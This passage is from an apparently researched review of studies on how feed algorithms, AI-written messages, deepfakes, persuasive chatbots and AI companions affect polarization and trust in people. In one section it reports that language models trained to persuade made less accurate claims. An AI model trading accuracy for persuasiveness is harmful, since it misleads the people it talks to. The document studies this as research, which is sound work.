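2. The algorithm responds to the reactions by showing the posts to more people.
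3. Users see so many of these posts that the hostility comes to look typical.
4. Users trust the other group less, while their trust in friends and family stays the same.

Researchers have some evidence for the first three steps. None of the experiments described here tested the last step, because none measured trust in a particular out-group.

### How hostile posts spread and come to look typical

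Whether hostile posts get more engagement depends on what researchers compare them with. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which sensational, moralizing or toxic posts, and posts hostile to an out-group, got more engagement than others. It also cites a field experiment that found a causal effect of toxic posts on engagement. But *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that hostile political posts on X got no more engagement than moderate political posts, although political posts in general got more than non-political ones. An algorithm that favoured politics would still spread hostility, since about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds counted as hostile.

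To measure the effect of ranking, researchers compare an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Smitha Milli and colleagues made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023 in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets each of 806 users would have seen under each ranking, then showed users both sets in random order and asked about every tweet. Twitter's ranking amplified divisive tweets. According to Stray and colleagues, the political tweets it recommended made users feel angry or sad.

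William Brady and colleagues had more control over the ranking because they ran their experiment on Bluesky, a social network similar to X that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, they randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, the third feed only reduced the influence of accounts that engagement ranking usually amplifies, and did not select posts for their political views.

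The engagement feed contained more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one. Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* puts the increase at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Few users seem to want such posts. Only 13.6% of participants engaged with a toxic post, and the top 5% accounted for 75% of that engagement. If the rest of the platform is similar, a small minority's reactions influence what everyone else sees.

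Brady and colleagues expected the engagement feed to mislead users about social norms, meaning what other people do and find acceptable. Its users did judge what their peers found acceptable about five points less accurately than users of the chronological feed. But some of their error was in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. They thought their peers were less tolerant of toxic political posts than those peers really were, so they had not mistaken the hostility in their feeds for something most people approve of.

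After the election, the engagement feed raised perceived dislike of the other party by about 4.5 points and of people's own party by about 3.5 points. Most of the change therefore looks like a more negative view of both sides rather than a wider gap between them. The feed that made extreme users less prominent made judgements of norms more accurate but did not significantly change animosity.

The clearest evidence that users come to see amplified posts as typical is from simulated social media. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people. Engagement ranking over-represented moral and emotional posts that agreed with the user's side, and users then overestimated how normal it was to post them. A ranking that favoured posts that appealed across groups reduced the problem, but led users to underestimate how normal some of the same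 content was.

People may not notice when a feed misleads them. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which 1,000 American liberals and conservatives each read a few short posts on political and social topics. Those who saw posts that their own side had approved of ended up with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than those who saw any other selection, but they rated the posts as more insightful.

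### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics working with Meta ran large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In separate experiments, they gave users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political ads. Stray and colleagues describe the effects on polarization and other political attitudes as robustly null. The chronological feed did change how much political content users saw, and it led them to use the platforms less.

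These results seemed to show that feed-ranking algorithms do not cause polarization. Later experiments suggest caution about that conclusion, because a chronological feed changes many things at once and switching an algorithm off may not reverse the effects it has already had.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position or number of hostile posts in participants' X feeds. Their browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and social distrust. A post with at least four counted as hostile. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to other participants' feeds. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

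Of the 1,256 people who completed the study, those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, and the true increase in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Seeing 23% more hostile posts had about as much effect as seeing 91% fewer. This may be because the extra posts all agreed with the participant's own politics, or it may be chance.

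The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts make people colder towards their political opponents, at least for a week. The researchers did not measure participants' trust; social distrust was a feature of the posts. They asked about warmth only towards the other party, so their results can't show whether people's feelings about their own party changed.

The experiment also does not show that X's algorithm was responsible, because the control feed was X's usual one. A chronological feed might have contained just as many hostile posts.

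### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between the two feeds at the time, and about three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic one, so the experiment measured the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

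People who switched on the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 SD towards conservative positions on an index of views on policy and current events, compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched it off did not move back. An index of partisanship and affective polarization hardly changed in either case (−0.004 SD for switching on and 0.002 SD for switching off).

The most likely explanation for the asymmetry is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did (27% of posts versus 22%) and far fewer by news organizations (11% versus 27%). New users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those users later switched to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this may also explain the null results on Facebook and Instagram.

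Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed reacted differently to the algorithm. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

The article reports no measure of social trust, but its lesson applies to trust too. If an algorithm has led people to follow accounts that make them suspicious of strangers, switching it off may not restore their trust. A researcher who saw no recovery could wrongly conclude that the algorithm had not reduced it.

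The lack of any effect on affective polarization does not contradict Piccardi and colleagues' findings. X's algorithm also raised the share of entertainment posts from 42% to 52%, so its effects on people's feelings about the other party may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by moving only the hostile posts.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Of these experiments, only the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reports an effect on social trust. Stray and colleagues held a competition for feed-ranking algorithms that might improve relations between groups. They chose three entries, added two algorithms of their own, and tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025.

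The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged, replaced or added posts before they appeared on the screen. The control group used the same extension, with the same short delay, but saw the platforms' usual ranking. The table shows how the people assigned to each ranker changed compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

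| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization (SD) | Social trust (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | −0.015 | 0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042* | 0.097* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | −0.020 | 0.041 |
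| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | 0.078 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044* | 0.068 |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | 0.062* |

Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 SD overall. The index behind this figure combines warmth towards each party with how comfortable people are having friends who support it. The gap in warmth shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. People became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, but neither change is statistically significant, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the fall.

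### How the challenge measured trust

Generalized social trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.062 SD, compared with the control group. The standard error is 0.029 SD, so the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 3.3 points.

Stray and colleagues used the standard trust question from the General Social Survey with a slider from 0 ("Most people can be trusted") to 100 ("You can't be too careful"), so a higher answer means less trust. They report a positive number and describe it as an increase in trust, so they presumably reversed the scale before the analysis, but they don't mention doing so in their supplement. Without the reversal, the same number would mean that trust had fallen. They plan to release the data, and anyone who uses it should first check whether the scale was reversed.

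*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the plan that the team registered before the experiment, lists social trust as a secondary outcome, separate from ten primary outcomes that include affective polarization, mental health and support for political violence. The plan defined social trust as an index that combined the standard trust question with comfort at having friends from the other party. Stray and colleagues call this a mistake and report the standard question alone, which is the better measure of generalized trust because the friendship question was already part of the polarization index. They write that the original index also rose significantly, but the supplement's tables show results only for the standard question.

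The supplement describes no correction for testing many outcomes. It reports eight survey outcomes for the five rankers combined. If the rankers affected none of them and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 34%. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by eight, which gives about 0.6%. Chance alone would produce a trust result at least as large as the one reported about 3% of the time, so that result would not pass this threshold, and neither would the result for polarization.

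But three of the eight outcomes were significant, the third being a small worsening in people's reported experiences on the platforms. That many would be significant by chance in fewer than 1% of such experiments, so the new feeds probably changed something, but the evidence that they changed trust is modest.

All five rankers had positive estimated effects on trust. This is mildly encouraging, but the five comparisons use the same control group, so they are not independent. Only the ranker that also moved toxic posts down had a significant effect on its own. The differences between rankers are too uncertain to show which works best.

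### Participants who dropped out

Only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants (40%) answered the last survey, in January 2025, and 53% answered either that survey or the one just before the election. The researchers had hoped to have up to 12,000 people at the end.

Dropout would bias the result if the new feeds drove away a particular kind of person. For example, if distrustful users left because the new feeds irritated them, the remaining users would look more trusting even if nobody's trust had changed. Stray and colleagues found no sign of this. Response rates to a later survey differed by only 0.3 percentage points between people with new feeds and the control group, and no single ranker had an unusual response rate.

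They also checked whether the people who stayed in each group were similar in demographics, party, social media use and initial polarization, and again found no difference. They do not list initial trust among these characteristics, so a bias is still possible, though unlikely.

It is harder to know whether the result applies to people outside the study. Fewer than 4% of the more than 250,000 people who began the screening survey ended up in the study. People who let researchers read and rearrange their feeds are probably more trusting than average, and may respond differently to a new feed.

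The trust result combines answers from the two later surveys. Depending on the ranker, people had used the new feeds for about four to eight weeks by the first of these and about three to four months by the second, and more people answered the first. The result therefore also doesn't show the effect after six months, even though the new feeds ran for about that long.

The election may also have affected trust. About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and the Democrats lost. McGill University's *Supporters of losing political parties express less trust in fellow citizens* (2026) reports that after elections, supporters of losing parties trust their fellow citizens less than supporters of winning parties do. The loss affected people with new and ordinary feeds alike, so it can't explain the 1.7-point difference between them. But the new feeds may have limited a fall in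 trust rather than raised it above its earlier level.

### Why the result does not show that feeds had lowered trust

The experiment gives some evidence that changing a feed can change generalized trust. Participants had little exposure to the changed feeds, however. They actively used the three platforms on their computers for an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones.

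*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues that a platform could achieve more by changing everyone's feed, because the change would reach phones, users who became less polarized would share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

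A more important limitation is that the researchers compared the five new feeds only with the usual ones, not with having no feed. Suppose average trust is 50 out of 100 with the usual feeds and 51.7 with the new ones. If people would score 50 without any feed, the usual feeds have no effect on average trust and the new ones raise it. If they would score 55, the usual feeds lower trust and the new ones restore about a third of the loss. The experiment would give the same result in both cases.

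Some of the rankers could have raised trust without correcting any fault in the usual ranking. Add News, for example, supplied articles that participants would not otherwise have seen, so an increase in their trust would not prove that the usual ranking had lowered it.

The closest thing to a test of harm is a comparison between the two rankers that the team designed itself. Both moved constructive posts up, but only one moved toxic posts down. If demoting toxic posts raised trust, their usual prominence must have been lowering it. The ranker that demoted them raised trust by 0.072 SD more than the other. But the standard error of this difference is roughly 0.05 SD, after allowing for the control group that both rankers were compared with, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a clear difference would not show whether the platforms' algorithms had made toxic posts prominent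 or users had chosen to follow people who write them.

The experiment also can't show whether the radius of trust, R, changed, because the researchers asked about trust in "most people" and not in family, friends, strangers or foreigners. Stray and colleagues write that the rise in trust is consistent with a better attitude towards people outside one's own party. It is equally consistent with more trust in everyone, including friends and neighbours.

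The compassionate posts and personal stories in the new feeds may also have changed whom participants pictured as "most people", but the survey included no question about this.

### Filtering toxic posts and loneliness

In the University of Warwick working paper *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) unexpectedly found that making feeds less hostile worsened users' mental health. Their browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if a classifier predicted that at least a third of readers would call them toxic. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression among the 664 people analysed had risen by 0.15 SD compared with the control groups. Loneliness had risen by 0.34 SD, although this estimate comes from only part of the sample. Hiding a similar number of posts at random did not worsen mental health, so the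 effect seems to have come from losing toxic posts specifically.

The paper's main results don't include social trust. The nearest measures are how often participants expected discrimination in everyday situations, and how much of a bonus they thought people in another study had given to charity. Neither changed significantly. Both are beliefs about how other people behave, so these results are weak evidence against a large effect on trust. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

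The loneliness result still matters for the radius of trust. Much of the hidden content came from the user's own side. Depending on the platform, 37% to 48% of the toxic political posts favoured the user's party, 9% to 15% favoured the other, and the rest were unclear. Hiding toxic content also harmed mental health more among people whose feeds contained more posts by friends and other ordinary users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people can learn what those around them care about even from a furious post, and that hiding it leaves them feeling less connected.

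If people who feel less connected to their friends also come to trust them less, a cleaner feed could raise R merely by lowering in-group trust.

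## What AI-written content, chatbots and AI persuasion do to trust in people

Generated content can make readers doubt who wrote a message. Because fakes are easy to make, people may also stop believing true reports. Chatbots can argue for or against a group of people, and can take the place of human company.

### The Replicant Effect

Research on suspected AI authorship began before ChatGPT. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to read ten Airbnb hosts' profiles and rate whether each host would keep a clean home, care about a guest's needs and deal honestly. The hosts had written the profiles themselves, but a randomly chosen group of participants watched a short video of an AI system that had supposedly generated them. The 389 people in the analysis gave an average rating of 66.64 out of 100, whether they thought the hosts or an AI had written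 the profiles.

In two further experiments, participants were told that they were reading a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. They trusted hosts less if they suspected that an AI had written the profile, or if it was labeled as AI-written. Jakesch and colleagues called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*. It suggests that people penalize AI use when it sets someone apart, so the penalty could shrink once everyone uses AI.

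The ratings measure trust in particular strangers, which can fall without any change in trust in strangers generally. The experimenters asked about generalized trust after the ratings, but used the answers only to help explain the ratings. People who were more trusting in general gave the hosts higher ratings.

People often suspect the wrong writers of using AI. In six experiments reported by Jakesch (2022), 4,600 participants could not detect AI-written self-presentations for work, hospitality or dating. They took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author. AI can easily produce all of these, and readers may wrongly suspect a person who writes formally.

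### Disclosing the use of AI

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people generally lose trust in someone who admits to using AI. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona news article *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers who used AI fell by 20%. Saying that AI had only proofread the text didn't prevent the loss. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

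In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann examined why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter dismissing a colleague. Those who saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him 0.46 standard deviations less than those who saw no mention of AI. They also considered him less committed and less authentic, and his working practices less typical.

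Schilke and Reimann argue that people first notice that AI use is unusual, then question the person's effort and sincerity. If so, the loss of trust should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, which would fit the equal ratings in the all-AI Airbnb experiment. The evidence for this sequence is weaker than the evidence for the loss of trust, because the researchers measured these opinions but did not vary them. Saving effort is also less acceptable in a dismissal letter than in most other writing, so AI use may reduce trust more there.

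### When nobody mentions AI

People rarely disclose that a chatbot wrote their message. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what readers assume without that disclosure. They showed 647 Americans an email from a fictional sender, Alex, who was thanking a friend, applying to be a nanny, applying for an office job or giving a colleague feedback. The researchers told some participants that Alex had written every word, some that an AI had generated the whole message, and some that it could be either. They told the rest nothing about AI. All participants rated Alex on ten traits, including trustworthiness.

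Participants rated Alex 1.69 SD lower when they knew an AI had written the message than when they knew Alex had. A reminder that the message might be AI-generated lowered the rating by 0.43 SD. But participants who received no information rated Alex as highly as those who knew Alex had written it.

Zhu and Molnar also estimated how likely participants thought AI authorship was after the reminder. They assumed that an uncertain reader averages two impressions, one of a sender who wrote the message and one of a sender who used AI, and weights each by its probability. This gives

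probability of AI = (uncertain rating − human rating) / (AI rating − human rating)

With average ratings of 0.13, 0.39 and −0.94, the probability is about 20%. Yet 46% of participants said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. These figures aren't directly comparable, since polishing a sentence is different from generating a whole email, but participants seem to have been less suspicious than their own chatbot use would justify.

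Experiments that reveal AI use therefore probably overstate how much AI-written messages reduce trust in ordinary life, at least while readers seldom consider that an AI may have written what they read. Some readers have begun to suspect it. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analysed 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers, collected in early 2026, and found that 4.4% suggested an AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (based on only 37 reviews) and below 6% in every other category. Some reviewers seemed to use "AI-generated" simply as an insult for shallow writing.

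### Whether suspicion falls more on strangers and foreigners

Suspicion of AI would narrow the radius of trust only if it reduced trust in outsiders more than trust in friends. There is some reason to expect this, because Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 34% of the people close to them had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, compared with 42% of Americans in general.

The emails show no such pattern. The estimated probability of AI authorship was 18% for the friend's thanks and 20% for the colleague's feedback, compared with 24% for the nanny's application and 14% for the office job application. The average was 19% both for senders the participant supposedly knew and for strangers. But the emails differed in more than the sender, and only about 40 people saw each email in each condition, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

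Suspicion of AI use may also depend on a writer's apparent nationality or race. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed Americans press releases attributed to invented freelancers, whose names and photographs suggested a gender, race or nationality. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers had edited half to sound more like AI. Participants suspected AI in 42.0% of cases when the freelancer appeared to be East Asian and 35.1% when the freelancer appeared to be a White American. This difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not after controlling for writing style. Participants suspected men more than women, but did not differ significantly in their suspicion of Black and White freelancers.

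Participants were less willing to hire freelancers they suspected of using AI. Willingness fell from about 75 out of 100 at the lowest level of suspicion to 40 at the highest, and the drop was similar for East Asian and White American freelancers. Suspicion of AI may not explain the whole drop, because participants who disliked a freelancer's press release may have been quicker to suspect that a chatbot wrote it.

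### Games in which an AI decides for a player

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) examined behaviour rather than ratings by having 2,905 people play five games in pairs. ChatGPT sometimes made decisions for one player in each pair, but that player still received the money. In the versions that disclosed ChatGPT's role, the other player chose what to do if a human had decided and what to do if ChatGPT had.

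In an all-or-nothing trust game, 74% of players trusted a human partner, but only 62% did so when ChatGPT decided for the partner. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%. Some of this must be distrust of the software. But players also returned less money when ChatGPT had decided to trust them on a partner's behalf, even though the money went to the human partner. Instructing ChatGPT to follow the partner's stated preferences did not help.

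When players did not know whether a human or ChatGPT had decided, they played much as they did with a human, even though they expected partners to delegate. This agrees with Zhu and Molnar's finding that people seldom hold undisclosed AI use against others. Players also made the two decisions side by side, which may have exaggerated the difference between them, as the mixed profiles did in the Airbnb experiments.

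### Cooperation when others may consult AI

A smaller experiment at the University of Bonn found that uncertainty about AI can reduce cooperation (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026, *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*). Humans made all the decisions, but some could ask an AI for advice. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. A kept token earned its owner one coin, while a contributed token earned every member 0.4 coins, or 1.6 in total. The group therefore earned the most if everyone contributed, but each member earned more by keeping their tokens.

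Everyone in the main comparison was forbidden to use AI. Those who knew that the ban covered the whole group contributed 9.53 tokens on average. Those who learned that others might be using AI contributed 7.39, which is 22% less. The paper's figure is 29% because it divides by the lower average. With about 80 people in each condition, the difference has a standard error of roughly 1.2 tokens, so the true fall could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to more than four tokens.

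Participants' expectations of others reflect trust more closely than their own contributions do, and the expectations changed less. They expected others to contribute 7.3 tokens instead of 7.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Expectations did fall in a second game, where each person's payoff depended on the lowest effort in the group. Participants expected an average effort of 9.4 hours out of 20 if others might use AI, compared with 11.4 if nobody could. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they thought AI advice would help people coordinate.

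The Bonn result conflicts with that of Dvorak and colleagues, whose players did not react to possible AI use. One explanation is that the Bonn instructions drew attention to a ban that applied only to some people, which may have seemed unfair. Another is chance, since the Bonn experiment was much smaller.

Atella-Suri and Kube also measured generalized trust, which few studies do, by asking participants after the games how much they trusted people in general. On an 11-point scale, the average was 4.5 in groups without AI and 4.7 among those whose partners might have used it. They present this as a check that the groups were alike, but because the question came after the games, it is also a limited test of whether the games lowered generalized trust. The games had no detectable effect, although an experiment of this size could easily have missed a change of 0.2 SD.

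Whether people's distrust of AI-advised partners is accurate depends on the chatbot. When the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.3 Instant 100 times how much to contribute, it recommended contributing nothing in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing in 43 cases and the full 20 tokens in 54.

### Bots whose generosity people credit to humans

AI can also lead people to trust strangers too much. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues adapted the trust game so that players had to choose a partner. A player with ten points could keep them or give them to one of two candidates, and the chosen candidate would receive 30. Before choosing, the player could send each candidate a question. In some groups, a third of the members were GPT-4o bots, and the researchers did not tell the human players about them.

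The bots returned 19 points on average and the human candidates 11. Players chose humans about as often as bots and did not learn to tell them apart, even though the bots wrote much longer messages. In the first round, players expected human candidates to return 11.8 points, slightly less than the actual 12.9. In the last round analyzed, they expected 13.7 and the human candidates returned 9.7. In groups without bots, expectations stayed close to actual returns.

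Jiang and colleagues conclude that players had attributed the bots' generosity to humans, but this explains only part of the error. Between the first and last rounds, expectations rose by 1.9 points while the amount that humans returned fell by 3.1, so the gap grew mostly because people became less generous. The single-round figures are also uncertain because they come from only 15 groups.

In a second experiment, some players saw labels that identified the bots. These players chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds but only 42% of the time in the last five. The labels helped them recognize how generous the bots were but did not significantly reduce their overestimate of humans. On a platform with many polite bots, surveys could therefore show rising trust in strangers even if people's behaviour had not improved.

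### Deepfakes and doubts about true reports

Deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, video or audio, can mislead people and can also lead them to reject genuine material. *Echoes of Doubt* tested the second effect with 897 Canadian adults, some of whom watched videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The paper reports that the videos made people more likely to call online news false but no better at distinguishing true stories from false ones.

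Suppose someone reads ten true stories and ten false ones, and at first rejects four of the true ones and six of the false ones. After watching the videos, she rejects five true ones and seven false ones. She has become more suspicious but no better at telling true stories from false ones, because she rejects one more of each.

The best field evidence comes from an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Campante, Durante and colleagues showed a random selection of readers how hard it is to distinguish real images from AI-generated ones. This raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 SD and lowered trust in news, including trust in the newspaper, by 0.1 SD. Yet daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later, subscriber retention was 1.1% higher,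 equivalent to about a third fewer cancellations.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which a reliable source becomes more valuable as misinformation spreads, even if readers trust all news somewhat less. Readers said they trusted the newspaper less and then used it more, so survey answers may not predict behaviour.

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in news. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed explanations of how AI contributed to an article lowered trust scores and subscriptions, while a one-line notice did not. The detailed explanations also led readers to check sources more often, so some of the lost trust may have been sensible caution.

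None of these studies reports an effect on trust in people. The German experiment was registered as *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, a study of trust in institutions, specifically media outlets. A later trial with the newspaper's subscribers, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), examined news consumption and subscriptions.

The German result suggests how deepfakes might narrow the radius of trust. If people respond to fake strangers as these readers responded to fake images, they may rely more on people they already know. A woman who can no longer tell whether a seller's photographs are genuine might buy only from friends of friends. But if a fraudster cloned her son's voice, she would have reason to doubt calls from her family, and her in-group trust could fall too. The next newspaper experiment could distinguish these possibilities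 by adding a few questions about trust in family, friends and strangers.

### Chatbots that try to persuade

The largest trials of AI persuasion have measured opinions on political issues. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

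A change in someone's opinion about policy is weak evidence that their trust in people has changed. A chatbot might convince a man that his country should admit fewer migrants without making him expect the migrants next door to cheat him. But if it persuades him with invented crime figures, he may come to distrust those neighbors as well. A survey that asks only about the policy would not distinguish the two cases.

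*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* provides the closest evidence on how a chatbot affects feelings towards a group, and reports that people became warmer towards the other party. Testing trust directly would require randomly assigning people to a chatbot that argues for a group, argues against it or discusses something else. Researchers would then ask participants how honestly they expect the group's members to behave, and compare the answers with their trust in family and friends.

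### Chatbots and human company

A friendly chatbot that remembers details of a person's life could lead people to spend less time with each other. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in psychiatry* describes this danger and compares it with the harm that social media may have done to wellbeing, but offers no data on chatbots' effects on human contact.

Experiments on chatbots and loneliness have had mixed results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and socialized less with other people. This doesn't show that ChatGPT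 isolated them, because the researchers randomized whether people used text or voice and what they talked about, but not how long they used it. Lonely people may have chosen to talk to it for longer.

Even if chatbots replace human company, the radius of trust might not narrow. Weiss and colleagues found that few everyday interactions in Germany involve strangers, so a chatbot that displaced all kinds of contact in the same proportion would mostly displace time with family, friends and colleagues. If trust in these people fell as a result, R would rise. The effect would be different for someone who stopped asking shop assistants and passers-by for help but saw friends as often as before.

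### AI as a go-between for opponents

AI can also help people who disagree to talk to each other. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study of more than 5,000 people, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to draft statements that a divided group might endorse. The model based its drafts on members' written opinions and revised them after members criticized them. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided on the issues.

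In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle and colleagues arranged online chats about gun control between Americans who disagreed. In some chats, an AI assistant suggested more considerate ways to phrase a message, which the sender could accept or ignore. The suggestions improved the conversations and made people more willing to respect opposing views, but did not change their opinions on gun policy.

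That combination is encouraging because people can trust opponents without agreeing with them. But both studies focused on agreement or the quality of discussion, and respecting someone's right to an opinion is different from expecting them to treat you honestly. The benefit might also shrink if opponents learned that an AI had softened the words, given how people react to disclosed AI use in other settings.

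### What each study measured

No study in the table measured the same person's trust both in family or friends and in strangers or another group, so none can show whether R changed. Zhu and Molnar's study comes closest, but some participants rated friends and others rated strangers, and trustworthiness was only one of ten traits in the score.

| Study | AI component | Trust target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
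| Jakesch and colleagues | Profiles supposedly written by AI | Individual strangers | No effect if all the profiles were supposedly by AI; less trust in suspected hosts in a mixture |
| Schilke and Reimann | Disclosed use of AI | The person or firm using it | Less trust |
| Zhu and Molnar | Email written by AI | A friend, colleague or stranger | Much worse impression if known; no effect if unmentioned |
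| Kadoma and colleagues | Suspected use of AI | None; willingness to hire a freelancer | Lower with more suspicion, to a similar extent for East Asian and White American freelancers |
| Dvorak and colleagues | ChatGPT deciding for a partner | A stranger and the software | Trust of 62% instead of 74%; no adverse reaction if players were uncertain |
| Atella-Suri and Kube | Others possibly consulting AI | People in general | No detectable effect on trust; contributions 22% lower |
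| Jiang and colleagues | Undisclosed bots among the players | Human strangers in the game | Players expected too much of humans by the last round |
| *Echoes of Doubt* | Videos about generative AI | News stories | More disbelief, no better judgement |
| Campante and colleagues | Warning about AI-generated images | News | Trust 0.1 SD lower; more visits to the newspaper |
| *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* | Notices about AI use | News articles | Less trust after detailed notices only |
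| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuasive chatbots | None; opinions on issues | Opinions changed, most with models trained to persuade |
| *Synthetic Contact with AI* | Conversation with a chatbot | None; warmth towards both parties | Warmer towards the other party |
| De Freitas and colleagues | AI companion | None; loneliness | Less loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks of ChatGPT use | None; loneliness and socializing | Heavier users lonelier, cause unclear |
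| Tessler and colleagues | AI-drafted group statements | None; agreement | Groups less divided |
| Argyle and colleagues | Suggested rewording of messages | None; respect for opposing views | More respect, same policy opinions |

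## Assigning people to AI systems so that a change can be attributed

The effect of an AI system on trust depends on what people would have had instead. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to different feeds, or to different messages about a minority group, and then measure out-group trust on a scale from 0 to 100:

| AI system | Compared with | Difference in trust | What the difference measures |
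|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranked by predicted engagement (46) | Feed ranked by number of likes (47) | −1 | Predictions about each user |
| Feed ranked by predicted engagement (46) | Chronological feed (50) | −4 | Ranking of any kind |
| Hostile message written by AI (45) | Equally hostile message written by a person (46) | −1 | AI authorship |
| Hostile message written by AI (45) | No message (49) | −4 | The message as a whole |

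A company could report that its predictions lowered trust by one point while a critic reported that its ranking lowered trust by four, and both would be right. The comparison with a chronological feed also includes any effect of spending less time on the platform, as Facebook and Instagram users did when they were switched to chronological feeds.

The right comparison for a message depends on whether it would have been written without AI. AI is responsible for one of the four points if a campaign would otherwise have paid someone to write the message, and for all four if nobody would have written it because writers cost too much. An experiment that compares AI and human messages one for one therefore can't detect the harm AI does by increasing the number of hostile messages.

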